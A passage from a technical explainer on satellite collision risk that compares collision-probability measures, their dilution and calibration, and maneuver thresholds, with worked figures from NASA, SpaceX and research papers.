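Checks can also prevent unnecessary action. Suppose the probability is 0.002, with a 20 percent chance of rising to 0.01 and an 80 percent chance of falling to 0. Acting at once means a loss of 1. Checking first means an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, because the operator then acts only if the probability rises. This is why operators like to wait for more tracking even when Pc is above the threshold.

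The same method works for the conjunction with an estimated miss of 500 meters, if a maneuver again costs 20,000 dollars and the satellite is worth 100 million. Suppose new tracking would cut S to 100 meters in time for a maneuver. If S is now 1,000 meters, the new Pc has about a 1 in 35 chance of being high enough to justify a maneuver, and the tracking is worth about 3,700 dollars. If S is now 5,000 meters, the chance is only about 1 in 780, and the tracking is worth about 165 dollars. The tracking is worth less in the 5,000-meter case, even though the data are much poorer, because a collision is much less likely.

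To make this calculation, an operator needs to know how far Pc might move. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026) notes that the usual process relies mainly on the latest message and does not directly estimate how the risk may change in the next one. It proposes forecasting that change with machine learning. To decide whether to wait, the operator needs the chance that Pc will cross her threshold. A forecast of the most likely next value is not enough, because the most likely change is often a fall.

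Balch and colleagues also consider it prudent to gather more data when a conjunction is still several days away. Their disagreement with NASA matters most when there is no time left to do so.

### Measures that do not fall as the data get worse

Researchers have proposed several replacements for Pc that avoid dilution. This table compares them for the same conjunction:

| S | Pc | Maximum Pc | Does the three-sigma region reach the satellite? | P-value for a direct hit |
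|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | No | 0.000004 |
| 200 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | 0.044 |
| 354 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 0.37 |
| 1,000 m | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 0.88 |
| 5,000 m | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | Yes | 0.995 |

With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, an operator using Pc would maneuver only in the 354-meter case. An operator using maximum Pc, the highest value that Pc could reach if the uncertainty shrank and nothing else changed, would also maneuver in the 1,000-meter and 5,000-meter cases.

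**Uncertainty ellipsoids.** Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and maneuvering whenever the ellipsoids overlap, after allowing for the objects' size. Poor data make the ellipsoids larger and so more likely to overlap. If each ellipsoid extends four standard deviations, it has a 99.9 percent chance of containing the true position. At most 0.227 percent of collision courses would go undetected, provided that the errors are normal and the covariance matrices are right. The table uses a simpler version, with a single region for the combined uncertainty on the plane, three standard deviations in radius.

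**Plausibility.** An event is plausible to the extent that the evidence does not count against it. If an ellipsoid includes both collisions and misses, an analyst can call both plausible and assign no belief to either. The beliefs then don't add up to 1, which is how this approach avoids the false confidence theorem. Delande, Jones and Jah proposed using plausibility to judge conjunctions. Hejduk and Snow object that untracked debris always makes a collision plausible, whether or not the satellite maneuvers, so plausibility could never justify a maneuver. This objection applies only if the operator asks about a collision with any object, and she can ask about the object in the warning instead.

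A different problem appears in the analysis by Lee and Lee (2025), *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution*. When the objects are about to graze each other, the belief assigned to a collision is zero half the time, so an operator who waits for it to rise above zero will often wait too long. The overlap rule avoids this because the operator maneuvers the satellite as soon as a collision is plausible.

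**P-values and confidence intervals.** Elkantassi and Davison estimate the miss distance itself. The P-value for a direct hit is the chance that tracking errors would produce an estimated miss at least as large as the observed one if the objects were really on a direct collision course. In the simplest case it is

P = exp(−D²/2S²).

The formula for the P-value is the approximate formula for Pc without the factor R²/2S². That factor causes dilution, so without it the P-value only rises as S grows. An operator can also calculate a confidence interval, a range of miss distances compatible with the data. In one near miss that Carpenter and colleagues plotted, the lower end of the interval stayed at zero until 16 hours before closest approach.

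Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a P-value threshold of about 1 percent would give roughly the error rates that operators seem to want from a Pc threshold of 10⁻⁴. With that threshold, an operator would maneuver in every case in the table except the one at 100 meters. They also warn that P-values of 10 to 50 percent, which are common early in a conjunction, mean only that the data cannot yet rule out a very small miss distance, not that a collision is 10 to 50 percent likely. In the 5,000-meter case, an operator who mistook the P-value of 0.995 for a collision probability would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 500,000 if the Pc is right.

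Lee and Lee propose using a confidence distribution, which assigns a level of confidence to every range of miss distances and can place some of it on exactly zero. When the satellites are small compared with the uncertainty, the confidence in a collision is nearly the same as the P-value above. They show that this method prevents dilution even though false confidence remains for some claims, and argue that the two problems are separate. But as the data become useless, the confidence in a collision becomes equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An operator with a 1 percent threshold would then maneuver in 99 percent of cases.

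### How many more maneuvers

Hejduk and colleagues tested two of these measures on about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018, which involved twelve NASA spacecraft at around 700 kilometers. They counted the conjunctions in the dilution region that would have called for a maneuver:

| Days before closest approach | Pc above 10⁻⁴ | Maximum Pc above 10⁻⁴ | 95 percent ellipse reaches the satellite |
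|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 | 33 | 75 | 335 |

One day ahead, maximum Pc more than doubled the count and the ellipse rule multiplied it by ten. Maximum Pc raised the total workload less, by a factor of about 1.6, because more than half of the conjunctions that required a maneuver were in the robust region, where using maximum Pc changes nothing.

Hejduk and Snow repeated the exercise with data from October 2018 to December 2023, this time including the robust region. These are the yearly rates per spacecraft, one day before closest approach:

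| Lowest point of the orbit | Pc above 10⁻⁴ | Added by maximum Pc | Three-sigma ellipse reaches the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.14 | 1.13 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.83 | 3.54 | 247 |

Rates are higher in the lower band because drag is stronger there. Hejduk and Snow think the extra cases from maximum Pc would not disrupt operations much in the higher band. They consider those in the lower band more of a problem, but probably still manageable, because operators there can often adjust a maneuver they had to make anyway. They consider the ellipse rule unworkable because it would call for a maneuver about every five days in the higher band and every day and a half in the lower one.

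P-values would also add a lot of work. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025), Elkantassi and colleagues compared them with Pc on about 75,000 real NASA conjunctions, using data from around 12 hours before closest approach. Pc reached 10⁻⁴ in 315 cases. A P-value threshold of 10 percent flagged 5,246 cases but left out 79 of those 315. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ flagged all 315, along with 11,261 others. When Elkantassi and colleagues cut every position uncertainty to a tenth, the number of others fell to 1,594, so better tracking would remove most of the extra work. None of the conjunctions led to a recorded collision, so the comparison doesn't show which measure is right.

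Carpenter and colleagues tested which measure better distinguishes hits from misses. They altered each of 19,317 recorded encounters to create an artificial hit and an artificial miss. Both measures did well when the misses were wide, but when the misses were close, the P-value caught more hits at the same false alarm rate. This is good evidence that P-values rank difficult cases better, although they caution that the result may not carry over to real operations. They expect more false alarms in practice and want the method tested on a very large set of past conjunctions before anyone adopts it.

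Hejduk and Snow propose judging each measure by how much it reduces the risk over a satellite's lifetime. In their example, a satellite that never maneuvers has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a trackable object. The current method catches 90 percent of collision courses, which leaves a risk of 4 in 100,000. If the satellite is worth 100 million dollars, even a perfect measure could save only 4,000 dollars more over the satellite's lifetime. At 20,000 dollars per maneuver, the ellipse rule would cost about 1.5 million dollars more each year in the higher band. Counting the harm from debris might multiply the benefit by ten, but the rule would still cost far more than it saved.

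On these figures, even the one extra maneuver a year that maximum Pc would prompt is not worth making. But maximum Pc could help an operator decide when to request more tracking, since it identifies the conjunctions, only about one to four per spacecraft each year, where Pc is below the threshold but might rise above it. The operator would also have to consider how likely Pc is to rise that far. The 1,000-meter and 5,000-meter cases have the same maximum Pc, but new tracking is worth about 22 times as much in the 1,000-meter case.

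## Whether collision probabilities match how often collisions happen

If Pc is calibrated, about one in 10,000 conjunctions with a Pc of 1 in 10,000 would end in a collision without avoidance maneuvers. Pc could be miscalibrated because the formula assumes something false about where objects tend to pass, or because the covariance matrices are wrong. Collisions are so rare that counting them can't show whether Pc is calibrated.

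### The prior behind the standard formula

*Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, begins with orbit determination, the fitting of an orbit to tracking observations. If trackers could observe the same piece of debris on the same path many times, with only the measurement errors changing, their estimates of its position would scatter around the true one. The covariance matrix describes this scatter. An operator has to reason in the opposite direction, from a single estimate to where the debris might really be.

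Bayes' theorem connects the two. If y is the true position of the debris relative to the satellite as they pass (the miss vector) and x is the estimate, then

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / ∫ p(x | y) p(y) dy.

The tracking supplies p(x | y), but p(y) is a prior, which describes how likely each miss vector was before anyone tracked the objects. If p(y) is the same everywhere, it cancels, leaving a normal distribution centered on the estimate. The standard formula uses this distribution, so the usual Pc assumes that every miss vector was equally likely before tracking. Morris and colleagues credit *Space Oddity?* with first making this uniform prior explicit.

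A lack of data doesn't justify one particular prior. The standard formula treats every miss vector as equally likely before the data come in, and the usual defense is that an analyst then has no reason to favor one over another. But the analyst could just as well treat every miss distance as equally likely. With a combined radius of 10 meters, an estimated miss of 500 meters and an S of 1,000 meters, that assumption gives a Pc of about 1 in 130, while the standard formula gives 1 in 23,000.

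The standard assumption that passes are spread evenly across the plane is geometrically reasonable. The ring between 900 and 1,000 meters from a satellite has 19 times the area of the circle within 100 meters, so unrelated debris should pass through the ring about 19 times as often. If passes are spread evenly and the covariance matrices are right, the Pc values add up to the expected number of collisions, on average. With λ passes per square meter, that number is λπR², where R is the combined radius of the two objects. Tracking errors shift the estimated positions but leave them evenly distributed, and integrating Pc over all possible estimated positions gives πR² however large the errors are. The expected sum of the Pc values is therefore also λπR², although poor data spread it over more conjunctions.

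Morris and colleagues are more doubtful about a uniform prior, because a constant over an infinite plane is not a true probability distribution and puts infinitely more weight outside any circle than inside it. An analyst can restrict the prior to a large finite region, but the choice of region is arbitrary. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Pc barely changes if the region is large enough, so the infinite plane is mostly a technical problem. It matters more whether real passes are spread evenly over the few hundred meters or few kilometers around a satellite. Passes involving active satellites may not be, since operators steer these satellites away from predicted collisions and often keep them at set altitudes.

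### Adding up the risk to one satellite

To estimate long-term risk, analysts often combine the probabilities from many conjunctions into an aggregate Pc, the chance of at least one collision:

aggregate Pc = 1 − (1 − Pc₁)(1 − Pc₂) … (1 − Pcₙ).

When the values are small, this is almost the same as their sum. Morris and colleagues calculated it for the Hubble Space Telescope, which cannot maneuver, using the last message before each closest approach from 2021 to 2024, and got about 0.012. They call the natural reading, that about 12 of 1,000 Hubbles would have been hit in the same environment over those years, questionable at best. That reading requires the uniform prior to match how often different miss vectors really occur. Switching between the two radii given earlier for Hubble could also change the total by a factor of up to 3.5.

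Hubble's survival is very weak evidence about whether the figure is right. Its chance of surviving was 98.8 percent if the figure is right, and would have been about 89 percent if the true risk were ten times higher.

Another method compares aggregate Pc with a flux model, which treats orbiting objects like gas molecules and estimates how often they would hit a satellite of a given size. The two agreed for NOAA 20, a weather satellite at 830 kilometers, but aggregate Pc was much higher for ICESat-2, at 480 kilometers. Morris and colleagues had expected the uniform prior to make aggregate Pc too low, so the prior doesn't explain why it was higher for ICESat-2. The comparison was also inexact, because the flux model used hypothetical satellites 20 to 40 kilometers above the real ones.

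Carpenter and colleagues suggested estimating the prior from past conjunctions, using a gamma distribution for the miss distance. This prior gives more weight to close passes and so raises Pc. When Morris and colleagues tried it on the Hubble data, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own work. Even with a good fit, the predicted number of very close passes would depend largely on the type of curve the analyst chose, because most recorded passes are wide.

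The share of direct collision courses that an operator would recognize, calculated earlier from S/R and the threshold, doesn't depend on a prior. Morris and colleagues compared this detection rate with the reduction in aggregate Pc that maneuvers would appear to achieve, using a threshold of 10⁻⁴ one day before closest approach:

| Satellite | Aggregate Pc without maneuvers | Aggregate Pc with maneuvers | Apparent reduction | Detection rate |
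|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 0.037 | 0.0034 | 91% | 71% |
| Fermi | 0.012 | 0.0067 | 46% | 39% |
| NOAA 20 | 0.0043 | 0.0014 | 67% | 70% |

The two measures are close for Fermi and NOAA 20 but far apart for Terra. A few conjunctions with a very high collision probability could produce such a gap by chance. Morris and colleagues trust the detection rate more, provided the sensors' error models are correct.

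These rates are lower than the 90 percent in Hejduk and Snow's example of lifetime risk. At 39 percent, a perfect measure would save about $24,000 over the life of their $100 million satellite, compared with $4,000 at 90 percent. That is still far less than what the ellipse rule costs each year.

Morris and colleagues conclude that aggregate Pc is best read as a degree of belief. They warn against treating it as a collision rate when setting policy, but they don't ask operators to stop using Pc.

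### Whether the stated uncertainties are right

Even with a perfect prior, Pc would be wrong if the covariance matrices were wrong. Covariance realism is how well a prediction's stated uncertainty matches the errors later observed. To test it, analysts save a predicted orbit and compare it with one reconstructed from later tracking. After allowing for correlation between the errors, they divide the error in each of three directions by its stated standard deviation, square the results and add them up. If the covariances are realistic and the errors are normal, these totals follow a chi-squared distribution with an average of 3. An average of 12 would mean that the true standard deviations were twice the stated ones.

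Hejduk, Johnson and colleagues (2024) used this test in *The TraCSS Consolidated pathfinder* to compare the US military's catalog with one that companies built from their own tracking. They could not publish the military's figures, but they report that the covariances in the military's catalog were more consistently realistic, partly because the military had invested in modeling errors in the atmospheric forecast.

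They also compared the two systems' warnings for more than 4,000 conjunctions. In 584 of them, at least one system gave a Pc above 10⁻⁴. In 69 of those, or about 12 percent, the other gave a Pc below 10⁻⁷, low enough for NASA's analysts to stop following the case. An operator who received both warnings would have little idea what to do. The catalog that was better overall was not always the better guide in a particular case: in one dispute, the past accuracy of predictions for that object favored the military's result, and in another it favored the companies'.

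Carpenter observes in *Covariance Realism Is Not Enough* that making covariances "realistic" has usually meant making them larger. Even if a larger covariance is correct, it may still push a conjunction into the dilution region.

### Maneuvers nobody announced

The largest known errors involve satellites that maneuver. Kelso and Kuciapinski (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Limitations for Conjunction Assessments*, argue that comparing the US government's orbital data with operators' own trajectories reveals serious flaws in the government data. Kelso (2026), in *Today's Challenges in Space Situational Awareness*, reports that thousands of comparisons routinely show differences of more than 25 kilometers, and a few show differences of more than 10,000. In one case, the military's network had not tracked an active satellite for 240 days, although the satellite's operator was sending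 the military current data every day.

These figures come from the public catalog. Kelso argues that the military's more precise orbits must contain the same errors, since the public ones derive from them. But he notes that the military uses operators' trajectories when it screens for conjunctions, so the errors should matter most for satellites whose operators don't share trajectories. About a quarter of active satellites are missing from the data that operators share with his service, CelesTrak. Kelso and Kuciapinski write that the standard conjunction message masks even shared maneuvers, because it describes the orbit with a model of forces that leaves out the thrusters.

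Small maneuvers can greatly change Pc, as they did before the 2009 collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. Oltrogge, Cornelius and colleagues reconstructed the satellites' approach in *Addressing the Debilitating Effects of Maneuvers on SSA Accuracy and Timeliness*. About ten hours before the collision, Iridium 33 made two routine burns that each changed its speed by 2 millimeters per second. Without the burns, the predicted miss distance was 230 meters and Pc was 5 × 10⁻³⁴. With them, the miss distance was 45 meters and Pc was about 1 in 1,000. The Pc without the burns was well inside the robust region, where a low value is supposed to mean safety.

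After an unannounced maneuver, older tracking systems try to fit a single orbit to observations from before and after it, and may need up to a week to recover. Analysts can loosen the fit to avoid losing the satellite, but Oltrogge and colleagues warn that the stated uncertainty may then be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Operators' own data can also be poor. In a report to US regulators, SpaceX (2026) complains of trajectories from other operators with "unrealistic or overly optimistic covariances", and of some that show a satellite in a stable orbit hitting the ground. SpaceX does not say how many such cases there were.

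### Storms

Debris doesn't maneuver, but in low orbit it is subject to drag, the largest source of prediction error there. Parker, McCuen and Bishop (2026), in *Climatology of Orbital Propagation Error in LEO*, separated the error caused by the air density model from the error caused by forecasts of geomagnetic activity, which the model takes as input. They predicted a satellite's path using densities derived from its own accelerometer, using the model with the actual geomagnetic activity, and using the model with the forecast activity. The model caused more of the error most of the time, but the forecast was usually the bigger cause when errors were large enough to matter to an operator, mainly around geomagnetic storms.

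A geomagnetic storm affects every object in low orbit at once. Covariances that look realistic over a year can therefore be much too small for a few days, and the same hidden error then affects many of the conjunctions operators are handling.

### Too few collisions to count

If the true collision rate is p, the chance of seeing no collisions in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This falls to 5 percent when np = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after n cases without a collision is about 3/n. An analyst needs about 30,000 cases without a collision to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, and about 30 million to show that it is below 10⁻⁷. These must also be cases in which no one maneuvered to avoid a collision. Only 315 of the roughly 75,000 NASA conjunctions in the comparison with P-values had a Pc of at least 10⁻⁴, and operators usually do maneuver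 in those cases.

Pooling data on every object in orbit helps only a little. Pardini and Anselmo (2013), in *Review of Past On-Orbit Collisions Among Cataloged Objects*, compared a flux model with the record. The model implied about 4.9 collisions in low orbit between 1980 and mid-2013, and four had occurred. They call the agreement extremely good, but four events are compatible with any expected number from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the model could overestimate the rate by a factor of more than four or underestimate it by a factor of two. The comparison also can't show whether Pc is calibrated, because it tests only the flux model.

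Kelso points out that about 5,000 dead satellites and rocket bodies are not colliding with each other, and warns operators not to assume that their maneuvers have prevented many disasters. But Pardini and Anselmo expected only one collision between intact objects about every 13 years, so a long period without one is not surprising.

Even the count of collisions is uncertain. Three of the four collisions in Pardini and Anselmo's list together produced fewer than ten new cataloged fragments, so similar collisions could easily go unnoticed. In January 2026, a retired Russian satellite broke up far above low orbit, and Small Wars Journal's *Russian Spy Satellite Destroyed by Suspected Debris Strike in Graveyard Orbit* (2026) describes the cause only as a suspected collision.

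### What analysts can check instead

One option is to add up the Pc values for a whole fleet, counting only the risk left after maneuvers, and compare the sum with the number of collisions. This uses every conjunction, whatever its Pc. If the sum reaches 3 and there have been no collisions, the probabilities are probably too high. But Terra, Fermi and NOAA 20 together added only about 0.0115 in four years, so reaching 3 in the same period would take around 780 similar satellites. Starlink has far more satellites, but it maneuvers at much lower probabilities, which leaves less risk to add up.

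Near misses are far more common than collisions. If passes fall evenly across the plane, 10,000 times as many objects come within a kilometer of a satellite as within 10 meters. Oltrogge, Alfano and colleagues compared recorded rates of close approaches with calculated ones in *Evaluation of LEO Conjunction Rates Using Historical Flight Safety Systems* (2021). A check like this can reveal a wrong overall rate, or a prior that is badly wrong at the scale of kilometers, but tracking errors prevent it from showing whether passes are still evenly distributed at the scale of a satellite. Even reconstructed orbits are too imprecise for that. In the comparison by Hejduk and colleagues, the military's and the companies' reconstructions differed by more than 100 meters in about a quarter of cases.

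Comparing predicted positions with later measured ones gives the most data, because every tracked object can supply a new result each day. With 1,000 independent comparisons, an analyst can measure how often the true position falls inside a region that should contain it 95 percent of the time, to within about 1.4 percentage points. But a very low Pc depends on how often errors much larger than these occur. In the earlier example with S at 100 meters, a collision would require an error of five standard deviations, which should happen about once in 270,000 predictions. By the 3/n rule, an analyst would need about 800,000 comparisons with no error that large to confirm that such errors are no more common than predicted.

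Rare mistakes can therefore account for most of the true risk even when the covariances pass every practical test. Suppose that 1 prediction in 100 misses a maneuver, which effectively raises S from 100 meters to 1,000 for that prediction. The Pc in that example rises more than 20-fold, from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to nearly 5 × 10⁻⁷, and almost all of it comes from the predictions that missed a maneuver.

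## Where to set the maneuver threshold

Nobody can check very low collision probabilities (Pc) against experience, but operators still have to choose the Pc at which they move a satellite. The highest threshold in use is more than 30,000 times the lowest.

### Thresholds in use

The most common threshold is 10⁻⁴, which SpaceX calls the industry standard in its July 2026 report to US regulators. SpaceX uses 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 330 times lower. It once used 10⁻⁵, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*.

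The Space Data Association, an industry group, surveyed 20 of its members about their practices, and Alfano, Oltrogge and Arona published the answers in *SSA positional and dimensional accuracy requirements for Space Traffic Coordination and Management*. Most operators in low orbit begin a closer analysis when Pc reaches between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Those whose satellites have no thrusters wait until it reaches about 10⁻². They can change a satellite's path only by turning it to alter its drag, which may interrupt its mission for several days. In geostationary orbit, where close approaches are rarer, many operators look mainly at the predicted miss distance. Those who also use Pc have thresholds from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴.

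SpaceNews reported in June 2022 that Spire, which operates more than 100 small satellites, sorted warnings into three color bands by collision probability. Spire took no action on green warnings, which were below 0.1 percent. For yellow warnings, between 0.1 and 1 percent, analysts watched the trend and sometimes contacted the other operator. Spire had to act on red warnings, which were above 1 percent, starting with a call to the other operator, but it did not always maneuver.

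Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold is the cost of a maneuver divided by the cost of a collision. Each threshold therefore implies a ratio between the two:

| Threshold | Who uses it | Cost of a collision, in maneuvers | Implied cost of a maneuver if a collision costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | Spire (red band, 2022); some operators without thrusters | 100 | $1 million |
| 10⁻⁴ | Many operators | 10,000 | $10,000 |
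| 10⁻⁵ | SpaceX in the past | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | SpaceX now | 3.3 million | $30 |

Spire's threshold looks less strange if a small satellite is worth $1 million instead of $100 million (an invented figure). The implied cost of a maneuver is then $10,000. But this counts only the loss of the satellite, not the harm its debris would do to others.

Few operators seem to choose a threshold by working out these costs. Alfano and colleagues list other influences, including how many analysts an operator employs, how long a replacement satellite would take to build, and fear of "shaming" by competitors. The ratios are only implied by operators' behavior, and they hold only if Pc is calibrated. An operator who believes that Pc is generally ten times too low should set the threshold ten times lower.

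### How often a threshold catches a collision course

Suppose two objects are on a direct collision course. The calculated collision probability, Pc, is then its maximum value, about R²/2S², multiplied by u = exp(−D²/2S²), where R is the objects' combined radius, S is the standard deviation of the tracking error, and D is the estimated miss distance. Tracking errors make u equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

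The reason is that the estimated miss distance, D, exceeds any distance d with a chance of exp(−d²/2S²). For any v between 0 and 1, u is less than v when D is greater than S√(−2 ln v), which has a chance of exactly v. Pc is greater than a threshold T when u is greater than 2T(S/R)², so the chance that the threshold flags the collision is

P(detection) = 1 − 2T(S/R)²,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative.

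For a threshold of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 91.2 percent at S/R = 10 and 64.8 percent at S/R = 20, the same rates that Balch and colleagues got by generating random tracking errors. They also got 91.1 percent for a glancing collision at S/R = 10, so the formula's assumption of a direct hit makes little difference. Real uncertainties are usually wider in one direction than in the other. To account for this, Morris and colleagues replace S² with the product of the two standard deviations, in a version of the formula they credit to Sweetser and colleagues (2020).

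The detection rate reaches zero when S/R = 1/√(2T), where the highest possible Pc equals the threshold T. This ratio is about 71 for a threshold of 10⁻⁴, about 1,290 for 3 × 10⁻⁷, and about 7 for 1 percent. If a small satellite and a piece of debris have a combined radius of 2 meters, S must be below about 14 meters for a warning to turn red under Spire's 2022 system. Uncertainties are usually in the hundreds of meters, so Spire could have seen a green warning before a real collision.

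Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold can detect collisions with consistent reliability. An operator who wanted to catch 99 percent of direct collision courses would need a threshold of 0.01 × R²/2S², which changes with the data. For a combined radius R of 10 meters, the threshold would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ when S is 100 meters and 5 × 10⁻⁷ when S is 1,000 meters. This is the same as maneuvering whenever the P-value for a direct hit is above 1 percent, and it likewise requires many maneuvers.

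### What a lower threshold costs

The simplified model also gives the number of maneuvers. If objects pass evenly across the plane around the satellite, the number with an estimated miss distance below d is proportional to d², and the number that actually hit is proportional to R². Pc equals T when d² = 2S² ln[1/(2T(S/R)²)]. Dividing by R² gives the number of maneuvers for each object on a collision course:

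N = 2(S/R)² ln[1/(2T(S/R)²)].

| S/R | Detection rate at 10⁻⁴ | Maneuvers per collision course | Detection rate at 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Maneuvers per collision course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 780 | 99.99% | 1,900 |
| 20 | 92% | 2,000 | 99.98% | 6,700 |
| 50 | 50% | 3,500 | 99.85% | 33,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.4% | 102,000 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 85% | 950,000 |

At S/R = 20, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ catches nearly all of the collisions that the higher threshold misses, but takes about 58,000 more maneuvers for each additional collision avoided. Preventing one more collision therefore costs about $1.2 billion if each maneuver costs $20,000, and less than $2 million if each costs $30.

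Even with a threshold of 10⁻⁴, nearly all maneuvers turn out to be unnecessary. Stefan Frey, who runs the tracking company Vyoma, told SpaceNews that one could argue that 9,999 of 10,000 maneuvers made at a 0.01 percent chance of collision were not needed. His figure applies to maneuvers made exactly at the threshold. Many conjunctions that cross it have a higher Pc, so at S/R = 20 about 1 maneuver in 2,200 would prevent a collision.

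### How automatic maneuvering makes a low threshold affordable

SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance maneuvers for December 2025 through May 2026, including 65,137 by its first-generation Starlink satellites and 142,015 by the second generation. The yearly averages were about 36 per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite. Some of these maneuvers followed miss-distance rules that SpaceX applies alongside its Pc threshold. Over the full year to May 2026, the total was more than 355,000, over three times as many as in 2024, according to Pultarova. Frey estimated that operators in low orbit averaged two maneuvers per satellite per year in 2022.

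Starlink satellites can maneuver this often because no analyst has to study each warning. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a paper by NASA and SpaceX staff, describe how the system works:

1. The satellite receives the US military's conjunction messages, including those about objects that would matter only if it moved.
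2. About every ten minutes, the satellite's software recalculates its position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
3. If the satellite is going to drift out of its assigned position, the software plans a correction.
4. The software checks the planned path against the messages. If any Pc is too high, it adds a maneuver or changes one it had already planned, and repeats the check until the path is acceptable.
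5. Within 12 hours of a planned maneuver, only the part of the software that avoids collisions can change the plan.

Starlink satellites often correct their positions daily, so avoiding a collision may require only a change to a planned burn. If a maneuver creates another conjunction later, the software plans another maneuver. A satellite can also lower its solar panels so that they are edge-on to the other object. SpaceX said this cuts the chance of a collision by a factor of four to ten, Astronomy reported.

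Automation also lets an operator decide later, when the predictions are better. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a conjunction in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its planned path. Until five hours before closest approach, the predicted miss distance was about 9,000 meters. The other satellite then maneuvered, and the prediction fell to about 60 meters. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its response within an hour. SpaceX says waiting for human approval might have taken too long. The company is using this story to promote its tracking service, but with only five hours left, a system that needs several hours to screen a new path could not have helped.

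A maneuver that burdens SpaceX very little may still cause trouble for other operators. NASA and SpaceX have agreed that Starlink satellites will move and that NASA's will keep to their announced paths, with 24 hours' notice of any planned maneuver. This works as long as only one side maneuvers at short notice. If both satellites belong to automated fleets, each may plan a maneuver before it learns of the other's, and the two could steer into each other. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues conclude that such fleets need a much faster way to exchange plans.

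### The risk that remains across a fleet

A threshold that leaves very little risk for one satellite may leave much more for thousands. Morris and colleagues calculated that the weather satellite NOAA 20 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of colliding with a tracked object if it never maneuvered. An operator of 10,000 such satellites would expect ten collisions a year without maneuvers. At S/R = 20, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would leave 0.8 collisions a year, and a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would leave about 0.002.

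Each maneuver has to prevent a greater expected loss than it costs, whether the operator has one satellite or 10,000. Fleet size therefore does not by itself justify a lower threshold, but it does affect the costs of maneuvers and collisions. The operator of a large fleet can spread the expense of automation over many satellites, and debris from a collision would threaten thousands of its own satellites in similar orbits.

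Lewis and Skelton point out that operators have traditionally accepted the risk from conjunctions below the threshold, because avoiding them all would quickly use up a spacecraft's resources. Across a large constellation, these accepted risks can add up to a significant total. Maneuvers also leave some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a Starlink maneuver reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million. After a million such maneuvers, the expected number of collisions would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63 percent. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million total maneuvers as early as June 2027 and thinks it may exceed a million a year by 2030.

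His figure of one in a million must be rough, because it is higher than the 3 × 10⁻⁷ at which SpaceX maneuvers. If each of 355,000 maneuvers in a year left a Pc of one in a million, the expected number of collisions would be about 0.36. If SpaceX cut Pc to 3 percent of its threshold, as NASA recommends, that number would fall to about 0.003. SpaceX could therefore reduce this part of the risk by making larger maneuvers. But neither total includes risks that the Pc misses, such as an unannounced maneuver by another satellite, and these may be larger.

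### How much risk operators remove

COMSPOC, a company that sells tracking software and services, estimated how much of the collision risk in low orbit operators remove at different thresholds. It presented the results at a conference in Madrid in April 2026, as SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* reported:

| Threshold | With present tracking data | With data ten times as accurate |
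|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 7% | About 75% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 75% | 92% |

The two 75 percent figures agree with the detection formula. Its result depends on T(S/R)², so dividing T by 100 has the same effect as dividing S by 10. But by the formula for N, the operator with better data would need only a hundredth as many maneuvers. Daniel Oltrogge, COMSPOC's chief scientist, said a stricter threshold with present data would "flood" operators' systems.

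The estimates also imply that tracking quality varies widely. If every conjunction had an S/R of about 68, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ would catch 7 percent of collisions, as COMSPOC found, but a threshold of 10⁻⁶ would catch 99 percent, not COMSPOC's 75 percent. Some objects must therefore have much larger uncertainties, so even a very low threshold would miss many collisions with them.

Oltrogge, in *The confidence deficit in space*, treats the remaining 93 percent as evidence that the absence of accidents is mostly luck. But if a satellite like NOAA 20 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision in a year, avoiding one takes little luck. Oltrogge also writes that the software and data needed for better accuracy are already on sale, and his company sells them. This does not make the estimates wrong, but neither account gives the tracking errors or object sizes the model assumed, or how long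 before closest approach its operators decided whether to maneuver. Each of these could change the 7 percent considerably.

By contrast, Morris and colleagues calculated detection rates between 39 and 71 percent for Terra, Fermi and NOAA 20 at the same threshold. The difference may be partly because these satellites are large and NASA uses the military's more precise orbits. COMSPOC's 7 percent is therefore a poor guide to any particular operator's detection rate.

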